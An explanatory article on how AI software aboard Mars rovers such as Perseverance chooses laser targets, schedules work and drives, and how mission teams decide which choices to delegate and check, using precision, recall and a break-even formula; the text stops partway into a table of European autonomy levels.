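# Choosing rock samples with AI on a planetary rover: how much to delegate and how people should check the choices

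## From a rock in view to a sample in a tube

Perseverance is a six-wheeled NASA rover that landed in Jezero Crater, on Mars, on February 18, 2021. The crater once held a lake with a river delta. The rover studies the rocks there and seals small pieces of some of them in tubes, which a later spacecraft might bring to laboratories on Earth. NASA's *Mars Rock Samples* lists 43 tubes, of which 38 are for samples and five are "witness" tubes that record how clean the sampling system is. By August 2026 the rover had filled 30 of the 38. *Mars rover samples what could be one of the oldest rocks* (Stahl, 2026) reported that on October 24 the rover drilled another sample, its first in over a year, from a very old igneous rock. The team named the sample Singita.

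Nobody yet knows when, or whether, the tubes will reach Earth. NASA's budget proposal for fiscal year 2026 included ending the Mars Sample Return programme, after cost estimates had risen as high as $11 billion and the likely return had slipped to about 2040, according to Exame's *Nasa encontra possível pista de vida em Marte* (2026). The return matters for samples such as Sapphire Canyon, which came from a rock with leopard-like spots. Microbes might have left the spots, or chemistry without life might have produced them, and the rover's own instruments cannot determine which.

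People choose every rock that the rover drills and keeps. Software on board makes some of the smaller choices that come earlier, such as which nearby rock to hit with a laser. The programs are narrow. One traces the outlines of rocks in a photograph and ranks them by properties such as size and brightness; another checks X-ray data for particular minerals. Curiosity, an older NASA rover some 3,700 kilometres away, had the laser-targeting software first, as NASA JPL's *Here's How AI Is Changing NASA's Mars Rover Science* (2024) recounts. (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which built Perseverance and runs it.)

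### One rock, step by step

The mission collected its first two rock cores from a rock named Rochette in September 2021. A core is a cylinder of drilled rock, about 13 millimetres across and up to 76 millimetres long. While the rover was working on Rochette, Rachel Kronyak, a systems engineer at JPL, described the standard steps for taking a core, which take more than a week on Mars.

The rover's navigation cameras are a stereo pair on its mast, so their images show how far away a rock is as well as what it looks like. People use these images and maps made from orbit to decide where the rover should stop. Rochette was a float rock, meaning a loose one, beside a ridge whose top layer had resisted the wind, which suggested that the rock would also hold together under a drill. This mattered because the team's first attempt at a core, at a place named Roubion, had produced only crumbs that fell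 out of the bit, and the tube from Roubion contains Martian air.

Next, SuperCam, an instrument on the mast, fires a laser at a rock 2 to 7 metres away, typically 300 times per target. Each shot turns a speck of the surface into glowing plasma, and the light from it shows which elements the rock contains. In 2021, people picked all of the laser targets. Since May 2022, a program named AEGIS has picked some of the targets (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024, *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument*).

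If the rock still looks promising, people choose a spot on it, and the rover grinds away the surface there and blows off the dust with bursts of nitrogen. This leaves an abraded patch about 5 centimetres wide and 1 centimetre deep. According to Herd, Bosak and Hausrath (2025), in *Sampling Mars*, the team studies this patch in place of the core that will go into the tube, so they put it within a few tens of centimetres of the future drill hole, in the same type or layer of rock. The grinding is worth the time because instruments return considerably better observations from a clean patch than from a dusty natural surface, according to Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*.

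The rover now brings the instruments on its arm to within millimetres of the patch. PIXL maps the chemical elements in an area the size of a postage stamp by firing a narrow X-ray beam at thousands of points. SHERLOC uses an ultraviolet laser to look for minerals and organic compounds, and its companion camera, WATSON, takes close-up pictures. People decide what to scan, but software makes the last fine adjustments to PIXL's position and can hold the beam longer on a point where it detects a mineral the scientists have asked for.

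People use those results to decide whether to drill, and where. The rover spends a sol (a Martian day, about 24 hours 40 minutes) on light duties to charge its battery. The next morning, according to SciTechDaily, a small arm inside its body fetches a tube, warms it and then inserts it into the coring bit. Once the drill has cut the core, the rover photographs it in the tube, estimates how much rock is there, seals the tube and stores it. After the loss at Roubion, the team added a pause before sealing so that people could check that the tube held a core. The rover drilled the first Rochette core, Montdenier, on sol 190 of the mission and sealed it on sol 194. It both drilled and sealed the second, Montagnac, on sol 196. Montagnac is still on board. Montdenier is one of ten tubes that the rover left on the ground at Three Forks as a backup depot.

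### One set of commands per sol

Neither drilling speed nor signal delay, the usual explanation, accounts for most of the week that a core takes. NASA's *Space Communications* puts the delay between Earth and Mars at 4 to 24 minutes each way, depending on the planets' positions in their orbits. That rules out steering by joystick, but a question and its answer need at most 48 minutes. Even if Earth were above the rover's horizon for only half of each sol, the team could fit in about fifteen such exchanges.

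In practice, the mission plans for one uplink (the transmission that carries commands to the rover) per sol and schedules it for early in the Martian day, when Earth is in the rover's sky. *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022) describes "typically at most one opportunity" per sol, and sometimes one batch of commands has to last for several sols.

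The US Geological Survey's *Working on Mars Time* (2021), written by a member of one of the rover's camera teams, describes the timing of the cycle. Suppose the uplink is due at 08:00 Mars time. The rover carries out its commands during the day, then sends its data home in the afternoon and evening through spacecraft orbiting Mars (the downlink). The team on Earth starts reading the data at about 16:00, plans the rover's next activities overnight, and has the new commands ready for 08:00. The planning takes about six hours, according to Space Daily's *A Day in the Life of a T-DOC*, and the planners arrange for the most urgent data, such as pictures of a possible drill site, to arrive first.

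If the team requests information from the rover one morning, the answer can't affect what the rover does until the next morning at the earliest, whether the signal takes 4 minutes or 24. Any step that requires a person to see the previous step's result takes roughly a sol. Sampling Rochette involved several such steps. People had to see the rock before choosing where to grind, the ground patch before choosing where to drill, and the core before sealing the tube.

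Sometimes the wait is longer. A sol is about 39 minutes longer than an Earth day, so a team on Mars time starts work that much later each day, and few people can keep this up for more than a few months. When the team returns to ordinary office hours, its workday drifts in and out of step with the rover's. On some days, the team must write commands before the latest data arrive. Planners call these restricted sols because they can safely plan less for the rover to do.

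Driving creates a different gap because a laser target has to be chosen from an image taken after the rover's last move. Otherwise, the direction and distance would be wrong. After a midday drive, the rover is among rocks that nobody on Earth has seen and has no instructions for them, often with hours of usable time left before the next uplink. The main purpose of AEGIS is to use those hours.

### Three decisions that share a name

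"Sampling" is a slippery word in this field, because scientists and engineers use it for decisions with very different consequences.

The word "sample" can refer to where the rover measures. A geologist who points the laser at five rocks along a slope would say that the rocks sample the slope, although all five stay in place. A poor choice of target wastes some time and energy, but the team can usually choose again. People choose most of these targets, and AEGIS, the rover's targeting software, chooses some.

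Choosing with AI can also mean deciding how long the rover measures. PIXL's software is officially called "adaptive sampling", a misleading name because it collects no rock. It checks the readings during a scan, and where it finds a mineral on its list, it stops to gather more data from that point. NASA JPL quotes Abigail Allwood, the instrument's lead scientist, as saying that people on Earth would otherwise notice a hint of something in the data and then have to scan the rock again. With one uplink per sol, the second scan would have to wait for a later uplink.

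"Sample" can also refer to what the rover collects. Only a core or a scoop's worth of soil ends up in a tube, and the phrase "collecting a sample" is best kept for that. Tubes are scarce, and the rover cannot refill one after sealing it. Francis and colleagues count 170 laser targets that AEGIS had chosen on Perseverance by late September 2024, while NASA lists 25 sample tubes filled by then. The claim that "AI chooses samples on Mars" is true only of the laser targets.

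### Counting right and wrong picks

To judge a program that chooses rocks, people need a way to count its mistakes. In an invented example, a rover's software must pick the outcrop, which is rock still in the place where it formed, from ten rocks in front of it. Four are outcrop and six are float, and the software picks five rocks.

| Rocks | What they are | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
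| 1, 2, 3 | Outcrop | Picks them | Correct picks |
| 4, 5 | Float | Picks them | False positives |
| 6 | Outcrop | Passes over it | False negative |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | Float | Passes over them | Correctly left alone |

A false positive is something the software picks by mistake, and a false negative is something it should have picked but missed. Precision is the share of its picks that are right, here three out of five, or 60%. Recall is the share of the things it should have picked that it did pick, here three out of four, or 75%.

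Neither figure means much without the other. A program that picked all ten rocks would have perfect recall but only 40% precision, while one that picked only rock 1 would have perfect precision but only 25% recall. Time and energy also limit how many rocks a rover can pick. If there is time for only two laser measurements, recall in this scene cannot exceed 50% however good the software is, so low recall may be due more to the schedule than to the program.

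People also notice false positives more easily than false negatives. After a false positive, someone on Earth will look at the measurement and see that the rock is float. The rover takes no measurement of a rock it wrongly passes over, such as rock 6, so people find it only if the rover sends home the whole picture and somebody goes through it.

### How a choice can go wrong

Using precision and recall assumes that the difficulty is telling one kind of rock from another, which is often true. Bedford (2026), in *Perseverance Update*, describes pale rocks that SuperCam's measurements showed to be hydrated silica, a material that forms with water. They lie close to pale igneous rocks, and a person or program with only the photograph could easily have confused the two. AEGIS makes a simpler mistake of this type. Its usual settings favour light-coloured outcrop, and where there is little rock,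 it sometimes selects a light-coloured patch of regolith, the loose soil between the stones.

A rover can also identify the right rock but fail to measure it. Each laser point on the rock is only 1 to 2 millimetres wide, and SuperCam needs a fair estimate of the distance before it can focus. PIXL has a similar problem at a smaller scale because the rover's arm expands and contracts with the temperature, enough to spoil the aim. Six small motorised legs correct for this during a scan. Rough ground makes aiming harder still. Before the rover drilled a core named Main River in March 2025, PIXL could reach the freshly ground surface, but the approach looked risky for SHERLOC. *Navigating a Slanted River on Mars* (2025) describes how the team photographed the patch from another angle, modelled its cracks and bumps, and found a safe way to place SHERLOC on the spot PIXL had scanned. If the two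 instruments had measured different spots, comparing their data could have been misleading even if each set was good, and a table of correct and incorrect picks would not have shown the error.

Finally, a rock may still be a poor choice even when the software is right about it and the instrument hits it. Some rocks are too hard to drill. *Mars Has Its Charmes* (Klidaras, 2026) reports that the team wanted a core from a rock named Badger Peak, in the region where the rover later collected Singita, but found it too hard. For Singita they went to a flatter rock and used a less worn bit, according to *Newest Sample, Oldest Rock?* (Coelho, 2026). Other rocks are easy enough to drill but add too little to what the team already has. On the crater floor, the scientists ground patches into three rocks, Guillaumes, Garde and Montpezat, and chose not to core any of them, as the Mastcam-Z camera team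 notes. In the Singita region they ground thirteen patches before deciding what to collect.

This kind of value is hard to judge from the rock alone, because much of it depends on what is already in the filled tubes and what the team plans to put in the rest. One of the team's next goals in the region is a core from a younger igneous rock of a different type, so a second sample of Singita would presumably rank below it. Yet on the crater floor, the mission deliberately took two cores from each of four rocks, including Rochette, and later left one of each pair at the depot and kept the other on board.

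## Planning the rover's work around the delay

As long as people choose which rocks go into the tubes, the rover has to wait for their decision, usually until the next morning. Mission designers can't remove those waits, but they can give the rover useful work in the meantime and cut the time it spends awake and idle.

### One sol, hour by hour

The timetable below is invented. It keeps the 08:00 uplink and 16:00 downlink used earlier, and its drive is about as long as one Perseverance made on December 10, 2025, along a route the AI model Claude planned. That drive took two and a half hours, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), and covered 246 metres, according to R&D World.

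| Mars time | The rover | People on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Receives its commands | Know the site from the previous sol's pictures |
| 09:00–10:30 | Fires its laser at two rocks and photographs a ridge | Chose these targets overnight |
| 10:30–11:30 | Warms its wheel motors | Allowed an hour for this, to be safe |
| 11:30–14:00 | Drives | Chose the destination |
| 14:00–14:30 | Photographs the new site | Have not seen the site |
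| 14:30–16:00 | Naps | Have not seen the site |
| 16:00–19:00 | Sends its data home through orbiters | See the site for the first time |
| 19:00–08:00 | Mostly sleeps and charges its battery | Choose targets and write the next commands |

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) explains that the rover naps because it uses more power when awake than its nuclear generator supplies. The battery has to make up the difference, so an idle hour awake uses energy as well as time.

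Some of the waste in this sol comes from caution. The team doesn't know exactly how cold the motors will be or how many rocks the rover will have to steer around, so it allows more time for heating and driving than the rover will probably need.

The afternoon is harder to use well. After the rover photographs the new site, its next commands won't arrive for another 17 and a half hours. AEGIS, the targeting software, can use part of that time, and the team can also schedule work in advance that doesn't depend on a particular rock, such as a panorama or a film of passing dust devils.

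### Plans for several sols, and commands with conditions

A plan can cover more than one sol, which helps when the team is off work or the data will arrive too late. By Chien's count, Perseverance carried out 384 plans over 656 sols between October 2023 and September 2025, an average of about 1.7 sols per plan.

The order of work matters more in a long plan, because anything after a drive happens in a place that nobody has inspected. Curiosity's team wrote one plan on Monday, August 10, 2026, and another that Friday. Monday's plan scheduled close-up work on rocks the team could already see, followed by a 30-metre drive. Dries-Padilla (2026), in *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4982–4987*, reports that the new site had plenty of flat bedrock, but the rover's left front wheel was perched on a small rock. Moving the arm might have made the rover slip off, so the team gave up on brushing the bedrock clean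 and made only the measurements it could make safely. Nobody could have known about the small rock on Monday, so planning arm work for after the drive would have been risky.

Long plans sometimes contain little work because the rover needs to save power. On October 30, 2026, Curiosity's team was partway through a drilling campaign whose remaining steps would use a lot of power. Free (2026), in *Curiosity Blog, Sols 5056-5062*, explains that the team planned little work for the next three sols so that the battery could recharge. An instant radio link to Earth would not have let the rover do more on those sols.

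People can also send the rover a rule instead of a fixed instruction, and let it check the condition on the spot. A simple rule is to stop driving if the wheels slip too much. Perseverance measures slip with visual odometry, which compares successive pictures of the ground to work out how far the rover has moved. In late 2024 the rover crossed ground so featureless that visual odometry kept failing, which stopped its drives on two sols. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule that the team wrote for the next attempt. The rover could ignore most failures as long as visual odometry worked once every 20 metres. The engineers chose that distance because the rover's design should let it free itself even after its wheels have turned for 20 metres without moving it forward. The ground was also firm, so the rover was unlikely to sink. The failures continued for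 26 metres, until the rover reached ground with more visible features.

Conditional commands work only for situations that people have thought of. In this episode, the mission had two interrupted drives before the team wrote the right condition.

### Driving by onboard hazard avoidance

Without hazard avoidance on board, the team can safely plan a drive only as far as its existing pictures show the ground clearly. Perseverance's AutoNav software largely removes that limit. People choose waypoints and mark keep-out zones, which the rover must not enter. As the rover moves, AutoNav takes pictures, builds a three-dimensional map of the hazards ahead and finds a path to the next waypoint. In 2023 it took the rover through a boulder field about half a kilometre wide in roughly a third of the time that earlier NASA rovers would have needed, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance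 Do More Science on Mars*.

By October 11, 2026, Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres, farther than any other vehicle on another world. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026) puts AutoNav's share at about 90%, compared with about 5% for the early version on the rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Maimone and colleagues break the distance down by driving mode. Up to December 11, 2025, the rover covered 75% of its distance in the mode that steers around hazards and 23% following a path sent from Earth. Their paper also says that over 90% of the driving was "autonomous", presumably using a broader definition. The 75% figure is more useful to a designer who wants to know how often the rover could steer around an obstacle by itself.

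Long drives still take a good deal of human planning. Perseverance set its record for one sol, 411.7 metres, on June 19, 2025. The team scheduled the drive to start as soon as the motors were warm. They accounted for the tilt of the ground so that the rover could drive late into the afternoon without the low Sun shining into its cameras. The rover also had to check its heading against the Sun partway through, and the team timed this check so that it wouldn't have to stop and wait for the Sun to be low enough.

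Long drives create another problem because the rover's estimate of its position becomes less certain the farther it goes. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* explains that a person traditionally finds the rover on a map and sends the correction, which takes a complete communication cycle. In February 2026, Perseverance determined its own position this way for the first time. After a 159-metre drive, it photographed its surroundings and matched them to an orbital map the team had sent in advance.

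The calculation runs on a fast commercial processor that originally served the Ingenuity helicopter. Maimone and colleagues found at least 46 unreliable cells in its memory, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two answers agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. On the first full run, one attempt failed and the next two gave the same answer. Klidaras says the new software made drives longer and more accurate around Lac de Charmes, the region where the rover later collected Singita.

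AutoNav cannot get the rover to every rock that people want. At Midtoya, the scientists were interested in some bedrock, but the slope below it was so sandy that the wheels slipped by more than 94%, and the team went elsewhere. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* that AutoNav's mileage is evidence of good navigation but supports no conclusion about a sample.

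### The On Board Planner

For more than two years after landing, Perseverance followed a timetable that the team had fixed in advance. If an activity finished early, the rover waited until the next one was due to start. On October 5, 2023, the mission switched to the On Board Planner, software on the rover that rearranges the timetable. According to *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026), the planner adjusts on the spot for conditions on Mars and for how long activities actually take.

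The team sends the planner a list of activities, each with its predicted duration, energy use and data volume, and any activities that must come first. Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024) note in *Simple Planner on Mars2020* that these predictions are still cautious. But the planner can now compare them with the rover's actual battery charge and temperatures, and with what has already finished or failed.

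In the invented sol above, suppose the team allows the drive to start any time between 11:00 and 12:30. The motors are warm by 11:10. On a fixed timetable the rover would keep them warm until 11:30, but with the planner it leaves at once. The ground is easier than expected, so the drive takes 2 hours 5 minutes instead of 2 hours 30 minutes and ends at 13:15. The rover then photographs the new site straight away and finishes at 13:45, which is 45 minutes ahead of schedule.

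The team has also listed a 20-minute film of dust devils as optional. If the planner finds that the rover has enough time and energy, the rover makes the film and then naps. Otherwise, the nap starts at 13:45. The engineers had also meant the planner to check the remaining data volume, but they dropped this check because the benefit would have been too small.

Small timing changes don't require a new schedule. A lightweight process that JPL (2025) calls "flexible execution" starts an activity sooner when earlier ones finish early and later when they overrun. This reduces the load on the rover's slow main computer. The planner builds a new schedule when a plan starts, when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or ends well before or after its expected time, and about once an hour while the rover is awake. It builds an average of 16 new schedules a day, according to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien,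 2026).

The planner builds a schedule by taking the activities in a set order and finding a time for each. It also decides when the rover sleeps and when its heaters come on. Heating takes longer early in the day, when the rover is colder, but two activities that use the same heated parts can share one warm-up. The planner never moves an activity once it has placed it. This keeps the calculation short, but an early choice can take up time that a later activity needs, even when a different arrangement would fit both.

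The team can look for such problems before the uplink because its planning tools on Earth use the same core algorithm. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes one of these tools, Crosscheck, which shows why an activity didn't fit. The team might then give that activity a wider range of start times or remove another activity.

### What people keep fixed

People choose the targets and the measurements, and the planner can't add a rock to the list. People also set the hours in which each activity may happen, and they can tie an observation to an exact time if, for example, the lighting matters. They set a latest time for driving and don't plan any drive that would take the battery below 40%. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, writes that the engineers told the scientists that the planner would adjust times while the scientists would still control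 the content.

The rover took the Sapphire Canyon core, from the rock with leopard-like spots, on sol 1215, in the middle of a three-sol plan that the planner was running. People had chosen the rock, but the planner could adjust when the rover warmed up, worked and slept.

If two laser targets are both optional and the rover has energy for only one, however, the timetable determines which rock the rover measures. The planner goes through the activities in their set order without weighing their scientific value, so a team that cares which target is measured needs to check that order or make the more important target mandatory.

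The mission gave the planner this freedom in stages. Each early finish or failure can lead to a different schedule, so the engineers could not test every possible sol. They mostly tested one capability at a time, and also turned plans that the rover had already carried out on Mars into tests. Between May and July 2023 they tried the planner on the real rover, at first for about half an hour with dummy activities and finally for a whole sol of real work. After the switch in October, activities could start early or late but had to stay in the same order. The team later allowed the planner to reorder activities, extend drives and add optional work.

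By January 2025 the team had filed 25 problem reports related to the new system, about 15% of the mission's total since the switch. Most concerned mistakes that people caught on the ground. In one case an activity was left out of the schedule, partly because of a fault in the flight software, and in another the rover rejected a plan. None of the problems made the mission go back to fixed times.

### How much the planner has gained

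Chien and colleagues report that idle time has fallen significantly. The clearest energy saving came within two weeks of the switch, when two attempts to collect a core failed, on sols 942 and 947. Each time, the planner turned the rover off instead of leaving it awake for the rest of the scheduled work. According to Moffi and colleagues, this saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40% of the battery's charge, and let the team try again on the next sol instead of using that sol to recharge.

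The planner had also added nearly 800 metres of driving by late 2024, including 75 metres on a single drive. Waldram counts 13 kilometres of driving under the planner up to the end of January 2025, so the gain was around 6%.

Optional activities give a more direct measure of the extra science. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the work the team had asked for outright. He considers the avoided recharge sols even more valuable, because they bring forward every step towards a core. According to a paper covered in Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026), overall science productivity rose by more than 10%.

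These figures measure different things, and the rover has crossed different ground since the switch, so no comparison with the old system can be perfectly fair. But they are similar in size, and they fit the forecast made during the planner's development, which was a saving of about 70 sols over a primary mission of roughly 1,000. The gain is perhaps one extra sol of work in every ten, which is well worth having on a rover whose generator weakens every year.

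Better timing can also improve the data. One scientist was pleased when the planner filmed for dust devils two hours early, when they were easier to catch. SHERLOC, the ultraviolet instrument on the arm, works best within a narrow temperature range, and fixed timetables often overheated it because people allowed too much time for warming. The planner can start the heaters later on a warm day. But Waldram warns that SHERLOC does not tolerate flexible heating well, so the team has to be careful about how much freedom it gives the planner over the heating.

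### What is still slow

The planner can't shorten the wait for a person's decision. If the rover finishes grinding a rock 45 minutes early, for example, the next uplink still comes at its scheduled time.

Some of the energy the planner saves is also wasted. The team's predictions are still too pessimistic, so the team asks for less work than the rover could do, and the battery fills up. The planner then keeps the computer running to avoid overcharging the battery. More optional activities and more accurate predictions would help.

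Planning on Earth takes 6.5 hours on average, although the original goal was five. This matters most when the team keeps ordinary office hours, which line up with the Martian day only about every 37 days. For example, a team that works from 8:00 to 18:00 and has to send commands 16 hours after the data arrive can finish a plan in time only if the data come between 22:30 and 11:30 local time. If they come at 13:00, only five hours of the working day remain, and the commands are due at 05:00, before anyone is back. On these assumptions, and ignoring weekends, the team would be unable to use the latest data in time on about 17 of every 37 days. Five-hour planning would reduce that to about 12.

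The longest interruption comes about every 26 months, when Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth. The Sun disrupts radio signals, so missions generally stop sending commands for around two weeks. Perseverance also returns to a fixed timetable for this period, one of the few times it has run without the planner since October 2023. Until contact returns, the rover can do only what people approved beforehand.

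## Sorting choices by what a mistake would cost

People can approve choices in advance, as well as activities. It is better to set the rover's freedom separately for each kind of choice than to let it make all of them or none. The rover wastes hours between uplinks if it can't make any choices, but it may fill its tubes with the wrong rocks if it makes them all.

Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, developed a method of this kind at NASA in the early 2000s for a planned crewed vehicle called the Orbital Space Plane. They sorted the vehicle's functions into observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and scored each function from 1 (a person does everything) to 8 (the computer does everything). A questionnaire produced two limits for each function, one based on how far people would trust the computer and the other on how far the benefits would justify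 the cost. The designers were to use the lower limit. Launch functions tended to score higher because a launch leaves little time to think, and deciding scored lowest of the four types in every phase of flight. The team had not yet calibrated the scores, so it could only use them to rank functions against one another.

The approach also suits a rover, but the veto window would have to change. In the middle of the scale, the computer acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time. On Mars, with one uplink per sol, a window of a few hours would usually close before anyone on Earth could send a veto.

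### Four questions

A rover makes fewer kinds of choice than a crewed vehicle, and four questions are enough to sort most of them.

How much to delegate depends partly on whether an opportunity will expire before people can answer. Rocks on Mars usually remain available, but the rover loses its free hours after a midday drive if it waits for instructions. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science in Space*, recommend that machines handle opportunities that will expire, while keeping the option to pause and consult Earth.

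One way to sort choices is by whether anyone can undo the action. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) publishes the standard that European missions use for operating spacecraft, *Space segment operability* (2025). It calls a function "mission-critical" if running it wrongly, or at the wrong time, can permanently degrade the mission. Sealing a sample tube arguably fits this definition because a wasted tube can't be recovered, but firing a laser at an uninteresting rock doesn't.

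What does the action use up? The battery recharges, but drill bits wear out and the supply of tubes is fixed.

Would people see an error afterwards? They usually would if it was a false positive, but often not if it was a false negative.

| Choice | Does the opportunity expire? | Can anyone undo it? | What does it use up? | Would an error show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographing a rock | Often, after a drive | Nothing to undo | Minutes, energy, data volume | Yes, in the picture |
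| Firing the laser at it | Often, after a drive | No, but the marks are tiny | Minutes, energy | Yes, in the pictures and readings |
| Measuring a point for longer | Yes, once the scan moves on, unless the team repeats it | Nothing to undo | Part of the scan's time | Partly, because points the rover skipped have only short readings |
| Grinding a patch | Rarely | No, but there is often room for another | Hours, energy, some wear on the bit | Yes, in the pictures and readings |
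| Drilling a core | Rarely | No | Several sols of work, wear on the bit | A missing core would, but a poor choice of rock might show only in a laboratory |
| Sealing the tube | Rarely | No | One tube, permanently | As for drilling |
| Leaving a site | Rarely | Only by driving back | Access to every rock there | Hardly ever |

Leaving a site ends every other option there, and nobody learns about a good rock that the rover never examined. The decision is easy to underrate because it looks like an ordinary drive and uses no sample tube. A mission can let software steer the drive and still have a person decide when to leave.

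Drilling a core involves several choices. Wang and colleagues separate choosing a rock worth sampling, getting material from the intended spot, and keeping that material fit for analysis, since a system can succeed at one and fail at another. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission to the asteroid Bennu divided the work in a similar way. According to *AI Space Cortex* (2025), the spacecraft carried out a critical part of the sampling autonomously, but the team on Earth helped select the site and verify that the spacecraft had collected a sample. Material then blocked the flap meant to hold the sample in, and people directed the two-day effort to stow the sample.

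### A break-even rule

A rough calculation can combine the answers. Let V be the value of a right pick, C the loss from a wrong one, and p the chance that the rover is right. If the rover chooses, it gains V with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so its choice is worth on average

pV − (1 − p)C.

Let W be the value of waiting for people, which is what the mission gains on average from their choice, less the cost of the delay. The rover should choose if pV − (1 − p)C is greater than W. Adding C to both sides gives p(V + C) > W + C, so the mission should delegate when

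p > (W + C)/(V + C).

W is low when an opportunity expires, and C is high when an action is permanent or uses something scarce. The formula doesn't include whether errors are visible, but nobody can measure p unless they are.

For a laser target after a drive, suppose that V is 1. A wrong pick wastes a few minutes and a little energy, so C is 0.1 in this illustration. People can't choose a target in time to use the afternoon, so W is 0. The threshold is then 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. On Curiosity, AEGIS hit the kind of material the scientists preferred more than 93% of the time. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that aiming without intelligent targeting would have succeeded about 24% of the time. Even blind aim is above the threshold, so the case for the software depends on how much it improves on blind aim. With these values, a blind shot is worth 0.16 on average and an AEGIS shot 0.92.

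Let V again be 1 for a core. The loss from a wrong core is also 1, because it fills a tube that could have held a good one. Suppose that people always choose well and that the delay reduces the core's value by a tenth, so W is 0.9. The threshold is then 1.9/2, or 95%.

The higher stakes explain only part of the difference between 9% and 95%. If waiting for people had no value, the threshold for the core would be 50%. The rest of the difference comes from being able to wait for people, because the rock will still be there tomorrow.

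In reality, people make mistakes too. If they are right with probability q and the delay costs D, then W is qV − (1 − q)C − D, and the threshold simplifies to

q − D/(V + C).

The rover therefore has to be about as accurate as the team, minus an allowance for the delay. In the core example, the allowance is 0.1/2, or 5 percentage points. If the team chose well only 90% of the time, the rover would need to reach 85%. A mission applying this rule has to estimate the accuracy of both its scientists and its software.

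### How the threshold moves

The right answer for the same choice can change later in a mission. In these examples V is always 1, and the other values are again illustrative.

| Situation | C | W | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser target, when people can't use the time | 0.1 | 0 | 9% |
| Laser target, when people can choose for the same time slot | 0.1 | 0.9 | 91% |
| Core, with tubes to spare | 1 | 0.9 | 95% |
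| Core, with few tubes left | 3 | 0.9 | 97.5% |
| Core, when the rover must leave before people can answer and will not return | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| The same, with few tubes left | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| Core, when the rover has little life left | 1 | 0.4 | 70% |
| The same, with more tubes than it can fill | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% |

When tubes run short, a wrong core takes the place of a better one, so C rises. The threshold for an ordinary core barely moves, because it was already close to 100%. When waiting is worth nothing, the shortage raises the threshold more, from 50% to 75%.

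Even if a rover won't return to a site, it needs to choose samples by itself only when people can't reply before it leaves. Endurance, a proposed lunar rover, would collect samples along a route of nearly 2,000 kilometres and meet astronauts near the Moon's south pole, according to the *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025). It would probably not return to most of its stops. But a radio signal takes little more than a second to reach the Moon, so with a working relay the rover could often wait for people to reply before moving on.

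Letting the rover decide that a site is finished is also riskier if it can't drive back. Suppose W is 0.9. If the rover can return at a moderate loss (C = 0.3), it must be right 92% of the time. If it can't return (C = 3), it must be right 97.5% of the time.

The less time a mission has left, the larger the share of it each wait for Earth uses up. NASA has studied, but not funded, a lander for Jupiter's moon Europa that would last about 20 days. *ARIEL* (Ono, Doran and colleagues, 2020) describes software that would let the lander choose its own digging site, a decision that people on Earth have made through a lengthy process in past missions. Europa takes about 85 hours to orbit Jupiter, and the lander could communicate directly with Earth for only half of each orbit. It would have five or six periods of contact in 20 days, so a few questions to Earth could take up much of the mission. Joseph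 Bowkett, who led work on a prototype, told The Debrief that the short timeline, the batteries and the power needed to contact Earth were the main reasons for giving the lander more autonomy than Mars rovers have.

*Adaptive Science Operations in Deep Space Missions Using Offline Belief State Planning* (2025) notes that possible signs of life, such as cell membranes, can degrade within hours to days of sampling. Waiting for instructions could therefore mean losing the evidence the mission was meant to find.

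A mistake also matters less if the rover is likely to fail with some tubes still empty, because a poor choice of sample then wastes little more than the time spent collecting it.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each choice separately, but errors can share a cause. If a rover has seven tubes left and its software picks the right rock 95% of the time, the chance of seven wrong cores is less than one in a billion when errors are independent. If every error comes from the same bad setting, present in one mission out of twenty, the chance is 5%. Both cases average 0.35 wrong cores per mission, so the rule treats them the same, although losing the whole collection would be far worse than losing one core on each of seven missions. Shared errors occurred in a field trial with the rover Zoë, which misinterpreted one mineral in the same way each time because scientists had left a possible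 origin for it out of the rover's table.

The rule also assumes that V is known, so it is a poor guide to unforeseen finds. The AEGIS figure measures how often the software found the kind of material scientists had asked for, which Wang and colleagues distinguish from the quality of its discoveries. A rock of a kind nobody imagined might be worth a hundred ordinary picks and still match none of the settings. Proud and colleagues' questionnaire included questions about this risk: how likely an "outside-the-box" situation was, and how well the function would handle one.

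The value of the whole set of choices also matters. Xu and colleagues warn that a map built from places a machine chose to measure is not an unbiased picture of the whole area. If the rover always picks the brightest outcrop, scientists will learn little about ordinary ground, even if every pick is "right". Scientists planning Endurance disagreed over whether it should look for exceptional rocks or typical ones, and discussed collecting some samples at random along the route. A designer can do the same by reserving a share of the laser targets for random picks, though many of these would look like mistakes if judged one at a time.

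Finally, p has to cover every step from seeing a rock to obtaining a useful result. *Autonomous Decision Making*, by Ocón, Dragomir and colleagues, reports field tests in Germany of a rover that could look for interesting features and add them to its own plan. The planner was fast, averaging 0.23 seconds per new plan, but the system correctly achieved 10 of the 111 goals it handled, or 9%. The accuracy of the image software alone would have been a misleading value for p.

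### Europe's four levels

The ECSS standard describes four levels of autonomy for carrying out a mission. The standard doesn't classify Perseverance, but the right-hand column suggests roughly where some of the rover's functions would fall.

| Level | How the spacecraft works | Nearest function on Perseverance |
|---|---|---|
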